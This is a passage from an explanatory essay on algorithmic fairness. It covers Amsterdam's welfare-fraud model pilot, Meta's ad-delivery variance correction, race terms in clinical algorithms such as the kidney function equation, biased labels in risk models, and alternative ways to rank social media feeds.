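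The theorem concerns exact equality on all three measures at once. Lighthouse Reports makes a stronger claim, that reducing bias in the false positive rate will "invariably" increase bias on another measure. If Amsterdam had found more informative inputs and built a more accurate model with the same base rates, that model could have been a counterexample.

| | Non-Dutch, first model | Dutch, first model | Gap | Non-Dutch, better model | Dutch, better model | Gap |
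|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53% | 35% | 18 | 50% | 39% | 11 |
| False discovery rate | 33% | 40% | 6 | 16% | 21% | 4 |
| False positive rate | 44% | 26% | 18 | 20% | 15% | 5 |
| True positive rate | 59% | 44% | 15 | 70% | 65% | 5 |

Every gap shrinks, and a perfect model would close the last three completely. Hardt points out that perfect prediction always meets that proposal's standard, which requires the model to be equally likely to identify people who qualify for something good, whichever group they belong to. The gap in the share flagged would remain, because 60% of one group and 47% of the other would need investigating. Hardt's example is heart failure, which is much more common in men, so a test that flagged equal shares of men and women would have to be wrong about some people.

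The theorem matters most when nobody can find better inputs, because the designer then has to make a value judgement about which inequality to accept. Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the false discovery rate, which it considered too focused on the model's efficiency.

The reasoning is humane, but the measure divides by the whole group, including people who did make errors on their applications. If the city had wrongly flagged 15% of each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have faced a 37% chance of a wrong flag and an innocent Dutch applicant a 28% chance. Requiring equal false positive rates instead would make those chances equal, but it would also permit levelling down, in which the city equalises the rates by wrongly flagging more Dutch applicants. Raising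 the Dutch rate to 43.88% would mean investigating about 95 more innocent people in every 1,000 Dutch applicants, without sparing anyone else.

### Reweighting the training cases

When the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, people without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely than women. The city also measured its caseworkers' mistakes, which organisations rarely do, and found that they affected women and Dutch nationals more.

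The data team tried to correct the nationality gap by reweighting. It lowered the weight of non-Western applicants who had needed investigating and raised the weight of those who hadn't, and it did the opposite for Western applicants. A common formula for weights of this kind is:

weight = (share of cases in the group × share of cases with the label) / share of cases with both

To see the effect, take 1,000 invented training cases with roughly the base rates derived above, using Dutch and non-Dutch applicants for simplicity.

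| | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Dutch, needed investigating | 240 | 0.87 | 209 |
| Non-Dutch, did not | 160 | 1.20 | 191 |
| Dutch, needed investigating | 282 | 1.11 | 313 |
| Dutch, did not | 318 | 0.90 | 287 |

After weighting, 52% of each group in the training data appears to need investigating. Because these rates are equal, the model is less likely to treat inputs that correlate with nationality as signs that someone needs investigating.

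The weights could correct a bias or introduce an error, depending on why the rates differed. If caseworkers had wrongly labelled more non-Dutch applications, the weights undo some of their prejudice. If the difference was real, the model learns something false, and a flag comes to mean different things for different groups. The city admitted that its labels involved subjective judgement, so it's impossible to tell from the files alone which explanation is right.

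Reweighting worked by the city's measure, since Western and non-Western applicants ended up with almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially, so this time there was a trade-off in practice as well. Full-time parents, a group the city hadn't looked at, already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that gap widened too. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned of this sort of problem. Equal treatment of migrants overall doesn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular postcodes, and smaller groups have fewer cases to check.

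### The live pilot

In early 2023, the city had reason to be optimistic. In internal tests, the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Algorithm Register, a public list of government algorithms, stated that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics. The city also promised in the entry that an employee would check each flag before a full investigation and that a different employee would make the final decision.

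Smart Check went live between June and August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, or in April, according to the city's own pages. It processed nearly 1,600 applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals, so both of the first model's biases had reversed. Investigations mostly increased, and the chance that an investigation was justified hardly changed.

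The city's project page on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The disagreement is hard to resolve because, as Lighthouse Reports notes, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. Randomly assigning half of the applications to each method would have resolved it.

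### Why the results changed

A low threshold likely explains the extra investigations. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, and it had learned its scores from files in which more than half of the cases needed investigating. If only one in ten live applications did, and the cases were otherwise similar, a person who scored 0.56 would have only about a 12% chance of needing investigation. To flag people with a 56% chance, the city would have needed a threshold of about 0.92. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that raising it could easily have solved this part of the problem.

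A low threshold doesn't readily explain why the bias reversed. Live applicants may instead have differed from the people in the training files in more than their base rate. The model was trained on people officials had already decided to investigate, so it learned to distinguish between suspicious cases, but the pilot used it on all applicants. If officials had been quicker to suspect women and Dutch nationals, those in the files would be unrepresentative of the women and Dutch nationals who applied.

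Reweighting may also have overcorrected. The weights balanced one batch of applications and might not have suited the next. That could explain the reversal on nationality, but only indirectly the one on gender, because the city had not tried to correct for gender.

Chance is a more plausible explanation for the difference between men and women than the press coverage suggests. Suppose half of 1,600 applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the 800 men and 98 of the 800 women, or about 22% more women than men. A model that treated the sexes identically would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. If the true number of wrong flags was higher, chance is a less likely explanation. The city reasonably called a result of this size "inconclusive".

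Project manager Paul de Koning wanted about 12 more months of testing, which might have shown which of these explanations was right. But the testing would also have wrongly flagged real applicants. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be certain that the model didn't discriminate, and the city council agreed the following April. The project cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The city had once projected that it would save €2.4 million a year.

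Data scientist Loek Berkers, who worked on the model, objects that stopping also had victims, because it returned applicants to caseworkers whose bias the city had measured but not corrected. This is a strong objection to the standard of proof Groot Wassink applied, which no human process would meet, but a weaker one to the decision to stop, since the pilot gave no clear sign that the model was better than the caseworkers.

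### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Amsterdam abandoned its correction after a few months, but Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, used one across its US housing advertisements. In June 2022 Meta settled a case in which the federal government alleged that its algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide who saw these advertisements. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum, and agreed to develop what it called the Variance Reduction System.

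An advertiser chooses an audience, but Meta decides who within it sees the advertisement. Each time a user opens a page, the advertisements aimed at that person compete in an automatic auction. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will click or do whatever else the advertiser wants. If the model predicts that women are more likely to click on an advertisement for a flat, women will see it more often, even if the landlord didn't target either sex.

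The settlement defines the gap as a distance between two sets of shares. A group's eligible ratio is its share of all advertisements that the chosen audience saw over the past 30 days. Its delivery ratio is its share of the times Meta showed this particular advertisement.

variance = ½ × Σ | eligible ratio − delivery ratio |

The sum runs over the groups. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views but Meta shows the advertisement 40% to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. In other words, Meta would have to shift a tenth of the views from women to men. (This is a different quantity from the variance in statistics textbooks.)

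The system measures this gap repeatedly while an advertisement runs and adjusts the bid to shrink it. Suppose a housing advertisement has a bid of 10, an estimated action rate of 2% for one viewer, and a quality score of 0.05, for a total of 0.25. It loses to a rival advertisement with a total of 0.30. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 raises the housing advertisement's total to 0.31, so it wins. A machine learning module chooses whether to adjust the bid up or down, using the latest measurement and a numerical summary of the viewer, but not the viewer's recorded sex or estimated race. This adjustment works like a penalty that Meta applies during delivery instead of training.

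Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for how many housing advertisements must have a variance below 10% and below 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) reviewed the results for January to April 2024.

| Share of housing advertisements with | Target, at least 300 views | Result | Target, over 1,000 views | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
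| Sex variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta met every target, though it met some of those on race only narrowly. Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and pays with the department's consent, recalculated the figures from totals that Meta supplied. Guidehouse ran no advertisements of its own and received no information about costs.

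### What the system costs, and who pays

In each of 36 tests, Imana and colleagues placed the same advertisement twice, declaring one copy as housing to switch the system on. They used balanced lists of North Carolina voters and advertised products such as hair care, golf and university courses, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label. In the 18 tests that measured race, variance exceeded 10% every time without the system. The system reduced it to below 10% in all 18 tests and below 5% in 15. Sex variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests, so there was little to correct.

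The system therefore meets the settlement's requirements. But on the same $20 budget, an advertisement reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12.02% more. In four of six tests of the hair advertisement, which Meta's ordinary system showed mostly to Black women, both groups in the comparison saw less of it. This is a real case of levelling down, and the settlement does not forbid it.

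The targets have other weaknesses. They count views, not people, so showing an advertisement once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman would count as perfect balance. They also count all advertisements equally, however many views each gets. One of the race targets allows a platform to leave out 19% of advertisements. Using data on political advertisements, the researchers calculated that leaving out the largest 19% would exempt 78.9% of all views. They present this as a loophole and have no evidence that Meta used it.

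*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) notes that Meta volunteered to extend the system to job and credit advertisements. The correction was much weaker for these than for housing. Black users received 60–65% of views of the hair advertisement without the system, 55–60% when the researchers declared it as a job or credit advertisement, and about 43–44% when they declared it as housing. The difference suggests that binding targets mattered, since Meta had them only for housing.

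Imana and colleagues also tested a simpler method, splitting the $20 into four $5 campaigns for Black men, Black women, White men and White women. In the great majority of tests, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, and at a lower cost per person, so balance does not require the higher costs. The researchers don't offer budget-splitting as a finished solution. One difficulty is that it sorts people by race before showing them anything, while the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers targeting options related to race or sex. Meta would have to split the budget itself, and people who believe in equal treatment would object to that more than to the present system.

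Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and the settlement binds Meta after that only if its term is extended. It is unclear whether anyone sought an extension or whether the system still runs. The federal government is unlikely to put pressure on Meta, because it has turned against disparate-impact claims. A month after that date, *Introducing Graph API v26.0 and Marketing API v26.0* (Farah and Jain, 2026) still listed housing, employment and financial products as special categories with their own rules for choosing an audience, but those rules could remain even if Meta stopped adjusting bids. An outsider could check whether the system still runs by repeating the paired tests, which need only an ordinary advertiser's account.

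## Leaving out or using data about group membership

Amsterdam left gender and nationality out of its welfare model, and Meta's correction module doesn't use a viewer's recorded sex or estimated race. Both organisations still had to deal with gaps between groups defined by these traits. Designers have three options for the inputs. They can leave out race, sex and origin; a model that leaves out race is called race-blind. They can also leave out proxies, the inputs that reveal group membership indirectly. Or they can make the model race-aware, using group membership to correct errors that the other data would cause.

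### Why deleting a column often changes little

Other inputs usually carry much of the same information. Suppose half of the lender's applicants belong to group B, and the lender deletes the column that records this but keeps postcode, secondary school and first language. Each of these indicates the right group 80% of the time, and within a group the three are unrelated. If all three indicate group B, the odds that the applicant belongs to it are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, a probability of 98.5%. If group B has the higher default rate in the files, training will raise the risk scores of people with that combination to nearly what they would have been with the column in place. Real inputs overlap, so three would reveal less, but a lender may have hundreds.

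Leaving out data about group membership also doesn't fix a bad label. The hospital tool that predicted cost didn't use race, but it still underestimated how ill Black patients were.

Removing the proxies as well is more thorough, but it is hard to know where to stop. The lender could probably drop first language without losing much accuracy. Income and past missed payments may also differ between the groups, but the lender uses them to tell good risks from bad ones. If it deletes everything that correlates with group membership, it will have to treat careful and careless borrowers alike, including those in group B. Finding the proxies also requires the group membership data that the policy is meant to avoid, because someone has to try predicting membership from the remaining inputs and check the predictions.

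Many medical formulas, by contrast, use only a few inputs, such as race, age, sex and one blood test. The other inputs can do little to stand in for race, so deleting the race term can change the result for every Black patient.

### The dispute in medicine

*Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven disputed tools, including calculators for lung cancer, heart disease and birth after a caesarean. The argument for using race is that risks differ between groups, whatever the cause, and patients get better advice when estimates are accurate. Black men in the United States have higher rates of lung cancer than men of any other group, which researchers attribute to factors such as exposure to carcinogens and access to care. The American Thoracic Society has recommended models that include race, partly to find more high-risk members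 of racial minorities for screening.

Opponents answer that a race term makes a social category look like a biological fact and encourages doctors to treat patients by race. One of their main examples is a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of giving birth vaginally after a previous caesarean. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* reports that the original version gave Black and Hispanic women a 15–18% lower chance of success than White women. Critics suspected that doctors therefore steered these women towards another caesarean. Black and Hispanic women do succeed less often on average, but Coots and colleagues think race is probably a proxy for unrecorded facts such as income and access to care. In 2021 the calculator's developers replaced race with clinical facts such as chronic high blood pressure. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but they did not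 report accuracy for each group.

A race term can also reflect which patients happened to reach the hospital. One score for heart failure patients gives Black patients a lower risk of dying because they died less often in the training records. Coots and colleagues suggest this may be because the Black patients who got a specialist bed had been unusually well cared for. Patients who already see a cardiologist are more likely to get such a bed, and fewer Black patients see one. If a hospital that mostly serves poor patients used the same score, it could underestimate its Black patients' risk of dying.

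Coots and colleagues would settle such disputes by estimating how much each model benefits patients. To illustrate this, they used a national health survey of about 18,000 people to build two models of diabetes risk from age and body mass index, one of which also used race and ethnicity. The race-blind model badly misjudged the risk for some groups, underestimating it for Asian people and overestimating it for White people. Yet at the recommended threshold for a blood test, a risk of 1.5%, the two models led to the same decision for 94% of people. Using race raised the total benefit, measured relative to screening nobody, by only 0.2%.

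The gain is small because the people whose advice changed were mostly near the threshold. If a test's benefits equal its costs at a 1.5% risk, finding one case must be worth the cost of about 67 tests. Someone with a 1.7% risk then gains only 0.13 times the cost of a test from being tested, while someone with a 10% risk gains 5.7 times the cost. Coots and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation leaves out any stigma or mistrust caused by including race in the model. Because the gain is so small, a little of either could outweigh it.

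They are firmer in opposing separate thresholds by race, set so that every group is screened at the same rate. In data from a lung cancer trial, 62% of White participants had a risk above the recommended threshold of 2%, compared with 74% of Black participants and about 35% of Asian and Hispanic ones. To screen 62% of each group, doctors would have to lower the threshold to 1.2% for Asian and Hispanic patients and raise it to about 2.6% for Black patients. Some Black patients would then miss a scan likely to help them, for the sake of equality with a group at lower risk. This objection is convincing if the risk estimates are right and scans aren't scarce, but it is weaker when there aren't enough scans for everyone.

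### The kidney function equation

Doctors judge kidneys by the glomerular filtration rate, roughly how much blood the kidneys clean each minute, and a lower number is worse. Measuring it directly is difficult, so laboratories estimate it from age, sex and creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. In the studies behind the older equations, Black participants had higher creatinine than other people with the same measured function. The developers corrected for this with a multiplier:

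estimate for a Black patient = estimate for anyone else with the same results × 1.159

HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* gives this figure for one common equation and 1.210 for another.

The multiplier mattered most for transplants, because American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to collect waiting time only when their estimate falls to 20. Suppose a White patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine, and the equation puts both at 18 before adjusting for race. The White patient qualifies, but the multiplier raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9 (18 × 1.159), so the Black patient has to wait until the unadjusted estimate falls to about 17.3. If both patients' unadjusted estimates fall by two points a year, the Black patient starts collecting time 1.4 years later than the White patient.

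Sources disagree about whether the Black patient's kidneys were really working better. HCPLive reports that the old equations made Black patients look healthier than they were. Coots and colleagues maintain that the old equations were largely accurate for everyone, and that deleting the race term makes Black patients look sicker than they are. Inker and colleagues, who developed the new equations in 2021, found some support for both views. In their test data, the old equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by a median of 3.7 points. Deleting only the multiplier produced an underestimate of 7.1 points. Their new creatinine equation, refitted without race, underestimated Black patients' function by 3.6 points and overestimated everyone else's by 3.9.

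No equation based on creatinine alone was accurate for both groups, and the new creatinine equation divides the error about equally between them. A second new equation adds cystatin C, another substance in the blood, and Coots and colleagues report that it is roughly accurate for both groups without using race. This is better than keeping or deleting the race term, but it requires another blood test.

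A task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended estimating kidney function without race. The national transplant network followed by banning race-based estimates on July 27, 2022, according to a timeline from SRTR, the national registry of transplant patients. The ban did not help Black patients who had already joined the list late. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports that the network's board therefore voted unanimously in December to restore their lost waiting time, effective January 5, 2023. A transplant programme had to document that a patient's estimate was once above 20 with the race term and would have been 20 or below without it. The patient's waiting time then ran from the date of that estimate. Programmes had a year to check everyone on their lists.

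Unlike the race-blind ban, the remedy was race-aware, since only Black patients could get time back. It resembles the reparative admissions model, except that old laboratory records show how much time each patient lost, so no average is needed.

### Who gained and who lost

The ban alone changed little at first. OPTN, the transplant network, counted 6,629 Black patients joining the waiting list in the six months after the ban, compared with 6,605 before it.

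The correction did more. Khazanchi and colleagues, whose study HCPLive describes, analysed 181,314 people on the waiting list, of whom 56,344 were Black. Programmes credited 21,119 candidates with extra waiting time, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a largest gain of 21.2. The transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began. It then fell by 0.1 a month, but the rate for everyone else fell equally fast, so the decline doesn't suggest that the benefit wore off. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, a statement from the hospital group that led the study, presents the result as evidence that reparative approaches can work.

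The supply of donated kidneys is limited, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. The study found no significant fall in transplants among other candidates, but its margin of error allows for a fall of up to 1.8 per 1,000. Because there were more than twice as many of these candidates as Black candidates, they could have lost about three-quarters as many transplants as Black candidates gained, and the study might not have detected it. Such a loss would not be an argument against the correction, because the earlier queue had favoured these candidates by mistake.

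Many Black patients got no time back. CU Anschutz, a medical campus in Colorado, reports that programmes corrected 32% of Black candidates' listings over the following year. Some of the rest were ineligible, for instance because their estimates had never been between the two thresholds, and others were eligible but couldn't prove it. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* describes a hospital where 274 Black patients were eligible. Of these, 109 got time back, 104 lacked the required laboratory records, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and nine had died. A patient who first saw a kidney specialist when already on dialysis may have no earlier blood test to show. Critics blamed the race term for late referrals, among other harms, so the patients it affected most may have been the least able to prove that they were eligible.

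The new equation overestimates kidney function in people who aren't Black, so some of them now reach the threshold later. If it underestimates a Black patient's kidney function, a doctor may reduce the dose of a drug or withhold it, leaving the patient undertreated. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) has nonetheless joined pharmacy organisations in calling for race-free estimates in decisions about medicines. McGovern (2026) reports in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems have adopted the 2021 equation unevenly. Using different equations is also risky, since a patient's dose could depend on which one the pharmacist used.

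More medical specialties are moving away from using race, according to KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026). In a proposed class action over the old kidney equations, patients accuse UNOS, which has run the transplant network, of prolonging Black patients' waits by encouraging hospitals to use the equations' race term. The network replied that its policy was "silent" on how hospitals calculated kidney function, according to Law360's *Organ Network Says Kidney Race Bias Claims Can't Proceed*.

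### A cancer model that did worse without race

Dropping race from a model's inputs can hurt the group this is meant to protect when another input is less reliable for that group. Doctors ask about family history to decide who needs early screening for colorectal cancer. When a White patient's record shows no family history, it usually means that no close relative had the disease, but for a Black patient it more often means that nobody asked or that the patient didn't know.

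Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, tested this on 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. Black participants developed the cancer slightly more often (1.5% against 1.3% over ten years) but less often reported a family history of it (5.9% against 8.4%). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

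A race-blind model has to use the same figure for everyone, so this one raised the odds by 26% for anyone with a recorded family history. That was too little for White participants and too much for Black participants. The model also treated the lack of a recorded family history as equally strong evidence of low risk in both groups, and it underestimated Black participants' risk overall. The race-aware model had a term for race and another that let the effect of family history differ by race. When Zink and colleagues selected the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, 66.1% were Black under the race-blind model and 74.4% under the race-aware one.

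Including race changed who was flagged much more than it improved accuracy. In pairs of Black participants where only one developed cancer, the race-aware model gave that person the higher score 61.1% of the time and the race-blind model 60.8%, both only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. Including race mainly corrected the level of Black participants' scores, which matters when a threshold decides who is flagged, but did little to help predict which of them would develop cancer.

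A related study had mixed results. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, followed 4,230 patients after surgery and flagged anyone with more than a 5% predicted risk that the cancer would return. Without race and ethnicity, the model missed 12.0% of recurrences in Hispanic patients and 10.0% in Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients. Including race and ethnicity reduced these rates to 9.2% and 1.6%. But the model then flagged far more healthy patients in those groups, and it missed 7.9% of recurrences in White patients instead of 3.1%. On a measure that weighs missed cancers against needless tests, the model did slightly better without race, both for Black patients and for patients overall. Khor and colleagues conclude that simply omitting race may harm minorities, but their figures support this only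 for some minorities.

### When more inputs do harm

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that giving a model every available input, as Zink's result might suggest doing, can fail when the label is biased. They call using every input the "kitchen sink" approach.

Suppose two districts of equal size have uneven arrest rates, like those of Memphis and Nashville. In each, 20% of the people whom courts release commit an offence, but 50% of offences lead to arrest in the first district, which police patrol heavily, and only 25% in the second. A model that predicts arrest and uses the district as an input gives people scores of 10% in the first and 5% in the second. If the model has neither the district nor any other input that distinguishes people, it gives everyone a score of 7.5%.

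| | With the district | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the first district | 10% | 7.5% |
| Score in the second district | 5% | 7.5% |
| Average squared loss, judged by arrests | 0.0688 | 0.0694 |
| Average squared loss, judged by offences | 0.1763 | 0.1756 |

Including the district makes the model better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting offences. Both models greatly underestimate the true risk of 20%, but only the model with the district gives equally risky people different scores. A court that used this model and detained everyone with a score above 8% would detain everyone from the first district and nobody from the second. The developer wouldn't notice the problem, because the files record arrests rather than offences, and the loss on arrests went down.

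Arrest records make the problem worse. Someone with two past arrests has probably committed about four offences if they are from the first district and about eight if they are from the second. Among people with two arrests, those from the second district are therefore probably more likely to offend again. The model still gives higher scores to people from the first district, because they are more likely to be caught.

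Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a general condition. Let Y be the outcome the designer cares about, Y′ the label, Z the input in question and X all the other inputs. If the model's score changes in a straight line with Z, leaving Z out improves the predictions of Y whenever

Cov(Y, Z | X) is zero, or has the opposite sign to Cov(Y′, Z | X), on average.

Cov, the covariance, is positive when two things tend to rise together and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises. The bar limits the comparison to people with the same X. In the simple case without arrest records, living in the first district is unrelated to offending but positively related to arrest, so the model should leave out the district. When the model includes arrest records, the relationship with offending becomes negative, which strengthens the case for leaving the district out.

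The designer can calculate the covariance with arrests but not the covariance with offences. If 30% of people in the first district reoffended, the model that uses district would give the two districts scores of 15% and 5%, and it would predict offences better than a model that gave everyone 10%. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues explored this using 25,918 real felony cases and simulated offences. The model that left out neighbourhood did better if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest record, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. Someone who knows the local policing has to judge which is true.

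The researchers' test on the artificial hospital data, which didn't depend on such a judgement, compared two models trained to predict cost. One used 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic details such as race, sex and age. However many places the care programme had, the smaller model found more patients who went on to have at least three chronic illnesses, and it enrolled more Black patients.

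### Matching the policy to the error

Adding race helped in the cancer study, while removing it along with other inputs helped in the hospital study, because different parts of the data were wrong. In the cancer study, the label was fairly sound but an input was faulty, and race helped the model interpret that input. In the hospital study, the label was faulty, and the extra inputs helped the model reproduce the fault. Zink and colleagues warn that adding race may not help a model with a biased label.

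Leaving out only group membership is defensible when including it would rarely change a decision, as with diabetes, or when a better measurement can replace it, as cystatin C can. It is also the natural choice when a decision punishes someone. A patient whom a race-aware model wrongly flags gets an unnecessary test, but a defendant could go to jail because of what other members of a group did, and the model's average accuracy does not justify that.

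Removing proxies makes most sense when the label is biased and an input mainly tracks that bias, like the district when policing is uneven. It also makes sense when an input has no believable connection to the outcome apart from group membership. It is too broad as a general rule, because it could make a hospital discard family history for working badly for Black patients, even though it is useful for White patients.

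The case for using group membership is strongest when the label is sound, another input misleads the model about one group, no better measurement is available, and the decision offers people help. Colorectal cancer screening nearly meets all four conditions, but the race term should still be temporary, because a hospital will need it less once it starts taking careful family histories from everyone. The transplant correction has a separate justification, because the old formula had used race to delay particular patients. Someone who believes in equal treatment may see it as unfair that White patients get no time back for other laboratory errors, which is a reason to correct those errors too.

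### Whether to collect the data at all

Testing even a race-blind model for bias requires data on group membership, because testers must know who belongs to each group to compare error rates. Amsterdam could measure its pilot's bias only because it had records of sex and nationality. An organisation can collect such data for testing and keep it out of the model, but people may reasonably object to the collection itself.

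Data about group membership may not cover the people who most need it. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Ninety per cent defined groups by demographic traits such as sex and race, and only 19% used social and economic ones such as income or insurance. The researchers then interviewed patients, doctors and developers about three tools at Stanford's hospitals and identified eleven groups at risk, mostly defined by social and economic circumstances or by medical condition. A hospital that records only race and sex couldn't check how its tools treat those patients. Racial categories are also unreliable. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a survey of 60 fairness papers that found 14 ways of classifying race, none of which matched the US census, and warn that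 small changes in definition can double a measured disparity.

Filling gaps in the data can mean watching people more closely. A lender learns about a group by lending to its members, which most of them will welcome, but a welfare office learns by investigating them. If Amsterdam had wanted its model to be as accurate for a small migrant group as for everyone else, it would have had to investigate more of that group's members, and the burden of making the model fairer to the group would have fallen on them.

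Group data can also be used later for purposes other than the one people gave it for. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews. The officials who set up those registers had not intended this. An agency today can reduce the danger by storing group data separately, giving only independent testers access and deleting the data after each test. But it can't guarantee how a later government will use any data the agency still holds.

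Some people will refuse to state their group membership, and this can distort the measured error rate. Suppose a city tests its model on a group of 1,000 people, and 200 of them decline to state their origin because officials have treated them badly before. If the model is wrong about 10% of those who answer and 25% of those who don't, the city will report an error rate of 10% for the group when the true rate is 13%. Making the question compulsory would punish people for a distrust that the higher error rate partly justifies. The city could instead publish the number who refused and calculate what the group's error rate would be if the model were wrong about them more often.

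People can also refuse to disclose their group membership as a protest against the system. Those who think that a city shouldn't score welfare applicants at all have a reason not to help it score them more evenly. Refusing gives them limited protection, because the model can still use their postcode and apply to them what it learned from their neighbours. It protects them even less if the city treats a blank answer as suspicious or guesses their origin from their surname.

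## Changing what social media feeds maximise

Social media feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, so companies can decide what to show people without asking who they are. Critics say this steers people's attention for the profit of companies that sell advertising, and spreads hostility because hostile posts tend to get reactions. Researchers have tested several other objectives on real feeds. Some made supporters of rival parties slightly less hostile to each other, with small and uneven losses in engagement. It is less clear whether any of them reduced oppression.

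### Why engagement favours hostile posts

Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, found that posts about the opposing political side were especially effective at drawing comments and "angry" reactions. By then, Facebook had changed its ranking to give more weight to comments and reactions, under the slogan of bringing people closer together. This can create a loop in which someone comments on a post that attacks the other party, the system counts the comment as a sign of interest, and more attacks appear in that person's feed.

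*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking chose with those that people would have seen in time order. The political tweets that the ranking chose expressed more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary), which is enough to move a tweet from the middle of the range to about the angriest quarter. The chosen tweets also made readers feel worse about the other political side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

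The negative weights in X's formula are only a partial remedy. Someone who enjoys an insult to the other party won't report it, so these weights protect viewers from posts they dislike but do little for people attacked in posts that viewers enjoy.

### Four other ways to rank posts

Most of the proposed alternatives keep the weighted sum and add something to it:

new score = engagement score + b × bridging − t × toxicity

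Bridging measures approval across political camps. One simple version uses the lower of the approval a post would get on the left and the approval it would get on the right. Toxicity is a classifier's estimate of how likely readers are to find the post abusive. The designer chooses the weights b and t. A designer can also reserve some places in the feed for news, or drop the score and show the newest posts first.

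Here are three invented posts:

| Post | Posted | Engagement score | Approval on the left | Approval on the right | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insult to the other party's voters | 9:00 | 0.30 | 70% | 5% | 0.80 |
| A tenant's furious account of a landlord who evicted 40 families | 11:00 | 0.24 | 60% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Councillors from both parties explain a plan for more buses | 10:00 | 0.12 | 50% | 45% | 0.05 |

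Each rule puts them in a different order:

| Rule | Insult | Eviction | Buses | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 | Insult, eviction, buses |
| Add bridging (b = 1) | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.57 | Buses, eviction, insult |
| Subtract toxicity (t = 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.11 | Eviction, insult, buses |
| Newest first | 9:00 | 11:00 | 10:00 | Eviction, buses, insult |

Inserting news would keep these three in their original order and add a report from a chosen outlet among them. The weights matter as much as the terms. If t rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the buses come first at 0.095, the eviction drops to 0.04 and the insult drops to −0.10.

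### Effects on partisan hostility

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) reordered people's feeds on X without needing X's cooperation. Their 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed and sent it to a language model for scoring. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), the model checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About a third of the political posts participants saw met that test.

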